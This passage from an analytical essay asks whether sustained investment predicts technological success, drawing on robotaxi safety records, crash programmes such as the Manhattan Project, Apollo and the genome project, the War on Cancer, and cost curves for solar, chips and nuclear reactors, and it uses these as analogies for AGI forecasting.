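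Cruise's driverless cars also crashed more often than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that driverless Waymos crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while driverless Cruise cars crashed significantly more often. Both companies had billions of dollars and drove in the same city, so funding can't explain the difference.

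### Why demonstrations misled people

Suppose a self-driving car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles. It will complete a ten-mile demonstration without one 99% of the time, and more often if its engineers choose an easy route. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 362,000 a day. A fleet driving that far with the same error rate would make about 360 serious mistakes a day.

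A demonstration mostly tests common situations, which make up nearly all driving. A driverless taxi service must also handle rare ones, and proving that it can takes a huge amount of driving. If a car fails once every *M* miles on average, the chance of driving *m* miles without a failure is e^(−*m*/*M*), which drops to 5% when *m* is about three times *M*. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once in a million miles, its developer needs to drive it about three million miles without a failure.

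The last column below assumes a test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day.

| Target: less than one failure per | Failure-free miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 1 month |
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 10 months |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 8 years |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 82 years |

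A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least that safe. A single death during the test would raise the required distance by more than half, and showing that the cars were ten times as safe would take ten times as many miles. A major software update also weakens the case, because a different program drove the earlier miles.

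Developers can learn from simulations and from minor collisions, which are much more common than severe crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles with trained operators gave Waymo enough data to detect moderate-to-large differences in the rate of low-severity events. Detecting such differences for severe crashes takes more miles. A larger fleet would collect those miles faster, but it is hard to justify putting thousands of driverless cars on the road before the evidence exists. Companies therefore had to expand in stages, which limited how much more money could speed up the process.

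The car also gets harder to improve for the same reason. This test fleet would encounter a problem that occurs once every thousand miles many times a day, but one that occurs once every million miles only about every three months. This resembles Altman's logarithmic rule for spending on AI. AI agents that do office work have a similar problem, although their mistakes are usually easier to undo.

Waymo's cars still encounter rare situations that they handle badly. In April 2026 one of its empty cars detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

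Waymo has found it harder to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. It stopped freeway rides in May, and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which they drove past closure signs into construction zones, as Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reported. It updated the software and returned to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction zone. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). A further recall of 4,488 cars concerns 11 entries into closed lanes, and Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that there is no final remedy yet.

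These failures occur in a very small share of encounters with construction zones. Waymo said in May that its cars passed through more than 10,000 such zones a day. About a dozen incidents over seven weeks would be roughly one per 40,000 encounters, although the rate on freeways alone must be higher, because most of those zones were presumably on ordinary streets. California's regulators could still consider a car that performs this well too dangerous.

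### Driverless taxis in late 2026

| | Waymo | Baidu's Apollo Go | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides | Over 500,000 paid rides a week | About 250,000 a week in early 2026 | No comparable figure |
| Area | 15 US cities | 28 cities worldwide, including some tests | Eight cities in Texas and Florida |
| Fleet | About 4,500 | Over 1,000 in 2025 | 1,507 registered in Texas |

Waymo's weekly paid rides have grown tenfold from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Growth may have slowed since the spring. Waymo was already giving 500,000 rides a week in May 2026 and hoped to pass a million by the end of the year, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026), but in November InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still put the number at over 500,000. Waymo doesn't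 publish its exact fleet size, so the figure in the table comes from the latest recall. That figure fits a Bloomberg breakdown relayed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), with more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix.

Many people pay for self-driving rides, but the business still seems to lose a lot of money. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division also includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. In California, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove that quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

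Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, is the largest rival with published figures. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, more than double the number a year earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in China.

Tesla's fleet is harder to assess. It passed Waymo's in Texas registrations in November, but Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Tesla reached its first million miles without a human monitor only in September, when Waymo had already driven more than 200 million. A monitor still rides in each Tesla taxi in the San Francisco area.

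### Are they safer than people?

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It counts every crash that injured anyone, regardless of fault, and compares the rate with that of human drivers in the same counties, based on police records. It also adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because crowded districts have more crashes.

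Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an upward correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction is still about 74%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early study of 7.1 million miles that found a similar reduction of 80%.

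Waymo had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had (about three instead of about 58). Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would produce nine, the reduction would be about 85%. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, because at the American average there would have been only about three over that distance.

Waymo did this analysis itself, though other researchers can check it against crash reports published by federal regulators. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with latest-generation cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under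 Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

A bigger limitation is that the benchmark covers ordinary streets in places with little snow. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's worst recent problems occurred.

Evidence about the other companies is much weaker. Baidu reports one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres, and its chief executive claimed in November that Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The airbag figure means little without the rate for human drivers on the same roads. Tesla reported no notable incidents in its first 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). An average human driver in Waymo's cities would have about a 24% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

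### A late arrival or a smaller goal?

Supporters of the argument from investment can say that sustained investment produced driverless cars about a decade late, though the delays were shorter than that. Google fulfilled its 2012 promise near Phoenix three years late, and a large city service of the kind GM promised for 2019 arrived five to seven years late. This reading supports the arrival claim and also fits the idea that many companies try and one succeeds. Uber, Ford and GM all gave up developing their own driverless taxis, but Alphabet kept funding its effort. An investor who judged the field by its state in 2022 would have been badly wrong.

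Sceptics can answer that Waymo reached a narrower goal than the one the industry advertised. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes how the company maps the streets and tests its cars with specialists at the wheel before it opens in a new place. Its staff still help the cars remotely, about once every 200 miles in California. Nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself wherever a person can. On this reading, the record supports only the performance claim. More money and driving made the cars safer on streets the company had prepared for. Whether anyone will reach Level 5 remains open.

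The sceptics are right about the promises that Tesla and Lyft made. They are less convincing about Ford, GM and Waymo, which set out to build taxi services with limits. Waymo has expanded despite the need to map each city, going from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities by November. The claim that Level 4 taxis would arrive has held up well, though the claim about when they would arrive failed on either reading.

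AGI is more like Level 5 than Level 4. Waymo could choose its streets and stay off the freeway when its software wasn't ready, but AGI must by definition handle virtually any cognitive task, so its developers can't limit it in the same way. An AI company could likewise build a valuable product for a limited set of jobs without being close to AGI.

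## Crash programmes: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the human genome and cancer

Three programmes led by the US government are better examples for the argument from investment than driverless taxis are. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, Apollo landed people on the Moon, and the Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA. All three reached their goals on or near the planned date.

Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, estimated that the bomb and Apollo programmes each took 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in their peak spending years. The genome project never took more than about a hundredth of that. Its cost in the table is the sum of the yearly totals in the Department of Energy's *Budget*, which cover only American spending.

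| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of spending | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1988–2003 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| In today's dollars | About $33 billion | About $150 billion | About $8 billion |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | About 0.004% |
| Target date | 1944 | End of 1969 | End of 2005 |
| Result | Bomb test, July 1945 | Landing, July 1969 | Finished sequence, April 2003 |
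| Already known when large spending began | A splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons that can split others | How to put a person in orbit | The structure of DNA, and how to read short stretches of it |

The bomb had only a loose target date, taken from the first estimate, which allowed $148 million for work from 1942 to 1944. The project overran that period by less than a year but eventually cost fifteen times the estimate. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, could keep going because congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" in February 1944, without knowing what they were paying for. The government let the cost rise to keep to the date, whereas Congress limited spending on fusion and let the schedule slip.

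According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, around 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, received 4%.

### Four ways to separate uranium

Oak Ridge was meant to produce uranium-235, the form of uranium used in a bomb. It makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain the explosion. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the engineers had to separate them by weight, although an atom of uranium-238 is only about 1.3% heavier.

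In 1942 nobody knew which method of producing fissile material would work on an industrial scale, so the Manhattan Project's leaders backed three at once and later added a fourth.

| Method | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder throws heavier gas molecules outwards | Dropped in late 1942 after mechanical trouble |
| Electromagnetic | A magnetic field bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply | Worked, but slowly and at great expense |
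| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter gas molecules pass slightly more often through tiny holes in a barrier | Trouble with the barrier delayed it until 1945 |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules in a liquid gather near a hot wall | Added in 1944; gave only slight enrichment |

Gaseous diffusion shows why the plants had to be so large. The engineers combined uranium with fluorine to make a gas whose molecules have a relative mass of 349 if they contain uranium-235 and 352 if they contain uranium-238. Lighter molecules move faster, in proportion to the square root of the mass ratio, so one pass through the barrier raises the ratio of light to heavy molecules by at most √(352/349), or 0.43%. Getting from 0.7% uranium-235 to 90% means multiplying that ratio by about 1,240, which takes nearly 1,700 passes even with perfect barriers. Workers were putting up the building before the engineers had a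 barrier that could survive the corrosive gas.

By early 1945 none of the three remaining plants could produce enough bomb-grade uranium alone, so the managers ran them in sequence. The thermal diffusion plant raised the share of uranium-235 to nearly 0.9%, the gaseous diffusion plant raised it to several per cent and later past 20%, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to more than 80%. The uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb.

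If four methods each have an independent 40% chance of working in time, a manager who pays for all four has an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) that at least one will work. Oak Ridge did better than this calculation suggests, because methods that were inadequate alone worked well together. But the chances weren't fully independent, since all four methods would have been useless if uranium-235 had not exploded as physicists predicted. Paying for several approaches protects against engineering failures much better than against a mistake in the underlying science.

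As a separate hedge, the project made plutonium, another bomb fuel, from uranium in reactors at Hanford. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two without sorting atoms by weight. In 1944, however, physicists found that the reactors' plutonium would go off too early in the simple bomb design they had planned for it. Los Alamos had to switch most of its effort to a much harder design, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested it in July 1945. Physicists had known enough to start the project but did not know enough to avoid this crisis two years later.

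### The Moon and the genome

When President John F. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, the only American to have flown in space had spent fifteen minutes there. But the Soviet Union had just put a man in orbit, and engineers could calculate how much thrust a Moon rocket needed. They could also tell whether they had succeeded, because the goal was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home.

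Apollo is a weaker example of parallel approaches than the bomb. NASA compared three routes to the Moon, mostly on paper. It could launch one enormous rocket straight to the surface, assemble a ship in Earth orbit, or send a small lander down from a mother ship circling the Moon. It chose the lander in 1962, before it had spent most of the money. It built and tested alternatives mainly when a part did not work properly. When unstable combustion destroyed the Saturn V's main engines on the test stand, engineers tried one fuel injector after another in about 2,000 full-scale firings. The rockets alone cost $6.4 billion.

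The genome project finished two and a half years early and under budget, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) by the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American side. Congress had expected the project to cost $3 billion in 1991 dollars, and the institute put the final cost at $2.7 billion. (The table's figure is higher mainly because it isn't adjusted for inflation.) Many scientists had been sceptical in 1990, although researchers had been able to read DNA since the mid-1970s. The finished sequence was 99.99% accurate, although Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that first recommended the project, recalled that in 1988 its members weren't sure 99.9% was possible.

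Twenty centres in six countries shared the work of sequencing the human genome, and from 1998 they competed with a company, Celera. The public project mapped the chromosomes and then read them piece by piece, while Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to put the fragments in order. Both had drafts by June 2000.

The project's success also depended on how it defined "finished". The standard allowed fewer than one error in 10,000 letters, and no gaps except in regions that existing technology couldn't read reliably. The result covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, but only a little over 90% of the whole genome, according to the NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. Another consortium published the first gapless sequence in 2022, so a goal of sequencing every letter would have been met seventeen years late. The definition was sensible, since the missing regions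 appeared to contain very few genes. But it gave the project a flexibility that Apollo lacked, because getting most of the way to the Moon would not have met Apollo's goal.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

These three programmes are famous because they succeeded, but at least one programme with similar advantages failed. In 1946 the US Air Force began paying for work on a nuclear-powered aircraft, which could stay in the air far longer than one that burned fuel. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after the government had spent $1.04 billion, or roughly $10 billion in today's money. That is nearly a third of what the bomb cost and more than the genome project cost. In a 1963 review, the GAO found that nobody had flown an aircraft on nuclear power or even built a prototype.

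The nuclear aircraft programme had most of the bomb project's advantages. Engineers understood how reactors worked, a flight would have been a clear test, and two companies developed rival engines. General Electric's heated air directly in the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney's carried the heat to the engine in liquid metal. But officials kept changing the programme's purpose. GAO listed eight phases between 1952 and 1961, including a demonstration flight, a weapon, experiments with no flight planned, and a different weapon. Meanwhile, ballistic missiles and ordinary bombers were improving, so the Air Force had less need for a nuclear aircraft. In 1959 the Pentagon's research director thought a flight was still at least four years away, with an engine that "can just barely fly".

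Defenders of the nuclear aircraft can argue, as fusion's defenders do, that the programme never got the time and money it was expected to need. A General Electric chronology, *Giving Wings To The Atom*, records a 1948 forecast that a nuclear aircraft would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion. Kennedy cancelled the programme before the earliest forecast date, after about half that money had been spent. General Electric blamed the cancellation on the lack of a military requirement rather than on the technology. Even if the company was right, a clear test, known physics and rival designs weren't enough to save the programme once its sponsor had other ways to do the job.

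The Human Brain Project had a steadier goal but much less science to build on. It aimed to simulate a whole human brain on a computer. It advanced neuroscience, but ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without achieving that aim. According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers had objected from the beginning that the necessary technology was nowhere near ready.

Stine's comparison also includes American research on energy technology, which averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars from 1975 to 1980, the same as Apollo's yearly average. By 2008 it had cost $118 billion, against $98 billion for Apollo, yet people generally consider it less successful. The money was spread over many technologies and 35 years, so the totals aren't strictly comparable. But Stine also points to the goals of energy research, which sometimes conflicted: diversifying supply, protecting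 the environment and producing things that private customers would buy. By contrast, the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to be cheap.

### The War on Cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cancer cure, and called for the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon", according to the National Cancer Institute's page *National Cancer Act of 1971*. The act, which he signed that December, provided $1.6 billion over three years, according to History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021).

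The same article claims that Nixon promised a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. In May 1971, however, Nixon (1971) warned in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". The oncologist Otis Brawley told Retro Report that other people did expect a cure by 1976. Within a decade, critics were calling the effort a failure.

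The National Cancer Institute's budgets since 1972 add up to well over $150 billion before adjusting for inflation. That is already more than Apollo cost in today's dollars, and it leaves out spending by charities, drug companies and other government agencies.

There is still no general cure, but Americans are much less likely to die of cancer at a given age than they were in 1991. The age-adjusted death rate, which removes the effect of an ageing population, fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) estimates that this decline prevented 4.8 million deaths. Measuring from 1991 overstates the improvement since the act, because the rate rose for most of the following twenty years and peaked in 1991. But *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (2010) found that the rate had already fallen substantially below its 1970–71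 level.

To judge how much of this came from looking for a cure, we can use a modelling study of deaths prevented between 1975 and 2020, which the National Cancer Institute describes in *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors to* (2024). The bottom row of the table adds up the study's results for the separate cancers.

| Cancer | Deaths prevented | Less smoking | Screening | Treatment |
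|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% | – | 2% |
| Breast | 1 million | – | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | – | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | – | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | – | 100% | – |
| All five | 5.94 million | About 57% | About 23% | About 20% |

Screening here includes removing growths before they become cancerous. The five cancers account for less than half of all cancer deaths, so the shares could be different for the rest. But another study, by the American Cancer Society (2025), also found a large effect from the decline in smoking, which it estimated prevented 3.8 million lung cancer deaths from 1970 to 2022. Patient Care (2025) reports this as more than 51% of the total reduction in cancer deaths.

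The biggest gain therefore owed little to the search for a cure. The US Surgeon General had warned the public about smoking in 1964, seven years before the act, and taxes and smoking bans produced much of the rest of the gain. Critics complained that the institute kept favouring basic research over prevention and early detection, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*.

Treatment has improved too. The share of patients who survive at least five years after diagnosis has risen from about half in the mid-1970s to 70%. Earlier diagnosis can raise this figure without anyone living longer. A woman who dies of cancer at 70 has survived three years if her doctors found it at 67, but seven if they found it at 63. Earlier diagnosis explains less of the progress among patients whose cancer had already spread when doctors found it. Their five-year survival doubled from 17% in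 the mid-1990s to 35%, according to *Cancer statistics, 2026*.

### Why a cure is harder to aim at than the Moon

Cancer is hundreds of diseases, so a cure for one may do nothing for another. Doctors can now cure most cases of testicular cancer but few of pancreatic cancer. No single event would show that the programme had succeeded, and people still argue about how to measure progress. In the 1980s the statistician John Bailar used death rates to argue that the United States was losing the war on cancer. Lerner, in *John Bailar’s Righteous Attack on the “War on Cancer”*, thinks critics had reasonable grounds for calling death rates a misleading measure.

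Researchers in 1971 also didn't know what caused most cancers. In Time's *The Politics of Cancer*, Sol Spiegelman of Columbia University compared the search for a cure to attempting a Moon landing without Newton's laws of motion. One popular theory was that viruses caused cancer, and Nixon mentioned virus research first among his reasons for hope. The institute expanded its virus programme, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers. The work did help researchers identify oncogenes, genes that can drive a cell to multiply out of control, so the money bought some of the basic knowledge that a crash programme needs at the start. In a statement published by the Cancer History Project, Frank Rauscher, who directed the institute from 1972 to 1976, called the oncogene work perhaps one of the programme's most important legacies.

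Tumours also evolve. A drug that kills 99.9% of a billion cancer cells leaves a million, and if some of those resist the drug, the tumour can grow back from them. Feedback is slower too. NASA's engineers knew within minutes whether an engine had failed, but cancer researchers may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment helps them live longer.

Like a cancer cure, AGI lacks a governing theory and an agreed test of success. But its speed of feedback is much closer to Apollo's, because an AI company can test a new model on thousands of problems in a day.

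## Computer chips, solar panels and nuclear reactors

Unlike the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket, most technologies spread only as their price falls, so researchers keep long records of unit cost, such as the cost of a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. In many of these records, the cost falls at a fairly steady rate for decades. These steady declines are the best evidence that a trend can predict technological progress, although the records for nuclear power are evidence against this.

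In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the unit cost of aircraft fell by about the same percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Economists now call that percentage the experience rate. If a product starts at cost *C* and has an experience rate of *r*, its cost after *n* doublings is *C*(1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 20%, a $100 product costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

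| Technology | Experience rate | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.7 | 6 times |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 3.1 | 9 times |
| Onshore wind | 12% | 5.4 | 43 times |
| A technology at 8% | 8% | 8.3 | About 320 times |
| Nuclear fission | 2% | 34 | About 21 billion times |

Flanakin's *Is Fusion Finally Overcoming Its Challenges?* gives the rates for solar, batteries and wind, and Spider's Web's *Fuzja jądrowa to ślepa uliczka. Koniec marzeń o darmowej energii* (2026) gives the rate for fission. At fission's 2% rate, halving the cost would take 21 billion times as much nuclear capacity as exists today, which nobody will ever build.

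### Testing the curves on the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's formula did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. Computing improved much faster than most other technologies, but its costs followed the same kind of curve.

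They found that errors grew at "a typical rate of 2.5% per year". This describes the square root of a logarithmic error, so it doesn't mean that a ten-year forecast is off by 25%. Their solar forecast shows the size of the errors more clearly. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from household panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a typical range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or about a factor of five in either direction.

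Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a similar test with 6,391 forecasts made up to twenty years ahead. In their model, a technology's cost changes each year by its average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The average rates differ greatly between technologies.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|
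| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% |
| American cars | 21 | 8% |
| American milk | 79 | 2% |

If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. With five yearly changes, the typical error at twenty years is about nine times the error at one year. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this model implied, because one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Technologies that improved faster were also harder to forecast.

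Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen from about $1,910 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. If the price kept falling by about 10% a year, it would reach $0.15 in 2030. Their formula gives a 95% range of $0.02 to $1.18 for that year, and they estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

Prices in 2024 offer a partial check on this forecast. For that year the same formula gives 27 cents a watt, with a range from 6 cents to $1.28. Chinese factories were selling standard modules for around 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money, and some were losing money at that price. The actual price was therefore within the range but close to the bottom. The forecasters were right to expect a large fall, but a range whose top is more than twenty times its bottom would not have helped a manufacturer much in deciding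 what to charge.

The choice of technologies limits what these tests can show. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and cane sugar. This meant they tested how well trends continue in technologies already known to have improved over the whole record. A real forecaster can't know in advance which technologies those will be. Both groups also used whatever cost records they could find, so nearly everything in their data was already on sale. These tests can't show how often a trend lasts in a technology that isn't yet on sale, such as the tokamak, whose triple product improved for 26 years.

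### Why a curve needs a production forecast

An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production, so a forecaster must also know how fast production will grow to predict when cost will reach a given level. If a technology's cost falls 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, as solar's has, it will halve in about eight years if production doubles every three years, and in about 27 years if each doubling takes ten.

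*From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 analysis of rocket launches, makes this assumption explicit. In its central scenario, the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falls from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040 if payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year. If payload grew half as fast, the same cost curve would not reach $300 until the mid-2050s.

Production is harder to forecast than cost, even for an established product with decades of data, such as solar panels. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation had solar power supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, whereas an International Energy Agency scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2026, solar supplies well under a tenth of the world's energy. The agency's scenario looks too low, since solar already produced about 7% of electricity in 2024 and was growing quickly.

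Solar production could keep growing because panels, unlike fusion reactors, had buyers at nearly every price. Satellite operators bought them when they were extremely expensive. Later buyers used them for equipment far from the grid, and then governments in Japan and Germany subsidised them for roofs.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in cost comes from production. Production may instead rise because a product gets cheaper and sells more. If production and cost both change by a steady percentage each year, Wright's law and Moore's law fit equally well, and Nagy and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all the technologies they studied. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that experience curves forecast only slightly better than trends over time.

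The argument from investment is much stronger if Wright is correct, because paying for more production then speeds up progress. If costs simply fall with time, an investor who builds twice as many factories gets more panels but no faster improvement.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered weapons to fight the war and not because they had become cheap. This helps to separate the effect of production experience from that of a trend that would have continued anyway. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to each. So investment probably speeds up progress, but a forecaster who attributes the whole fall in costs to investment will expect too much from it.

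### How chips kept improving

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and the industry stayed close to that pace for decades. This trend is the best-known example of predictable progress, and people often describe it as if it happened by itself.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated how much research it took to double the density of computer chips. They divided the total research budgets of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, and output per researcher fell by about 7% a year.

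Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the last. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study, also devised the research model that Davidson used for AGI. In that model, a chip industry that had kept its research effort at the 1971 level would have raised density about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three millionfold. It would have taken 43 years to make the progress that the real industry made in 20.

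The count of researchers is approximate, because companies put some of the extra effort into power use, reliability and other improvements that a measure of density doesn't include. But even if the true increase were only ninefold, the trend would still have depended on a growing research budget.

The industry could afford this because revenue from each generation of chips paid for developing the next. Rising costs have still forced most manufacturers to stop competing at the leading edge. A leading factory now costs $20 billion or more, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in chip density in 1971 would have been right for decades, but only because buyers kept paying for research, which the density figures didn't include.

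### Nuclear reactors that got more expensive

Nuclear power and solar panels came into practical use in the late 1950s. Since then, according to Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar modules has fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while electricity from new American reactors has generally become two or three times as expensive. For several decades, experts underestimated American nuclear costs by about a factor of three.

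France had few of the problems that critics can blame for the difficulties of American nuclear power, such as its mixture of utilities, reactor designs and lawsuits. After the 1973 oil crisis, France's state-owned utility built 58 reactors of a few standard designs, with steady regulation and central planning. The programme achieved its main aim, and nuclear power came to supply about three-quarters of French electricity.

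Arnulf Grubler, in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010), estimated that the cost of building a kilowatt of French nuclear capacity more than tripled in real terms between the first reactors and the last. He called this "negative learning by doing". The utility had not published the cost of each reactor, so he had to infer the costs from its total investment each year.

In 2012 France's national audit court published the actual costs, which rose much less. In 2010 euros, the reactors at Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, cost about €1,070 per kilowatt. Those at Chooz, finished in 2000, cost €2,060, and the last pair, at Civaux, cost €1,370. Using these data, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (2015) that Grubler had overstated the increase. They also found that building the same design repeatedly saved money, but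 France lost those savings whenever it moved to a larger, more complicated reactor.

The dispute then spread to other countries. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reported that costs had risen only mildly in several countries and had fallen in South Korea. Grubler and two colleagues objected that these figures left out interest during construction, which can be a large part of the total cost. If a builder spends at a steady rate and pays 10% annual interest, borrowing adds about 30% to the cost of a five-year project and over 90% to that of a twelve-year one.

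The corrected French figures show a smaller rise in costs, but they still don't fit the experience curve. Despite standardised designs and steady political support, France's reactors cost more per kilowatt at the end of the 58-reactor programme than at the start. South Korea's record suggests that nuclear costs can fall under good conditions, but nobody has found a country where they fell nearly as fast as the cost of solar panels.

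Regulation explains part of the increase in reactor costs. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American regulators required changes to plants that were already half built, so workers had to redo finished work while interest accumulated. But Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), attributed more than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 to soft costs such as engineering and the supervision of labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules caused only part of that rise. Some of the soft costs may also result from regulation, so its total share is hard to quantify.

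Long gaps between projects raised reactor costs further. Wright's law assumes that manufacturers retain what they learn, but engineers retire and suppliers close. France started no new reactor between 1991 and 2007. It then took 17 years to build one at Flamanville, at about four times the original estimate, excluding interest. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, among the first that American companies had started in a generation, cost more than $30 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion.

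### What fusion plants might cost

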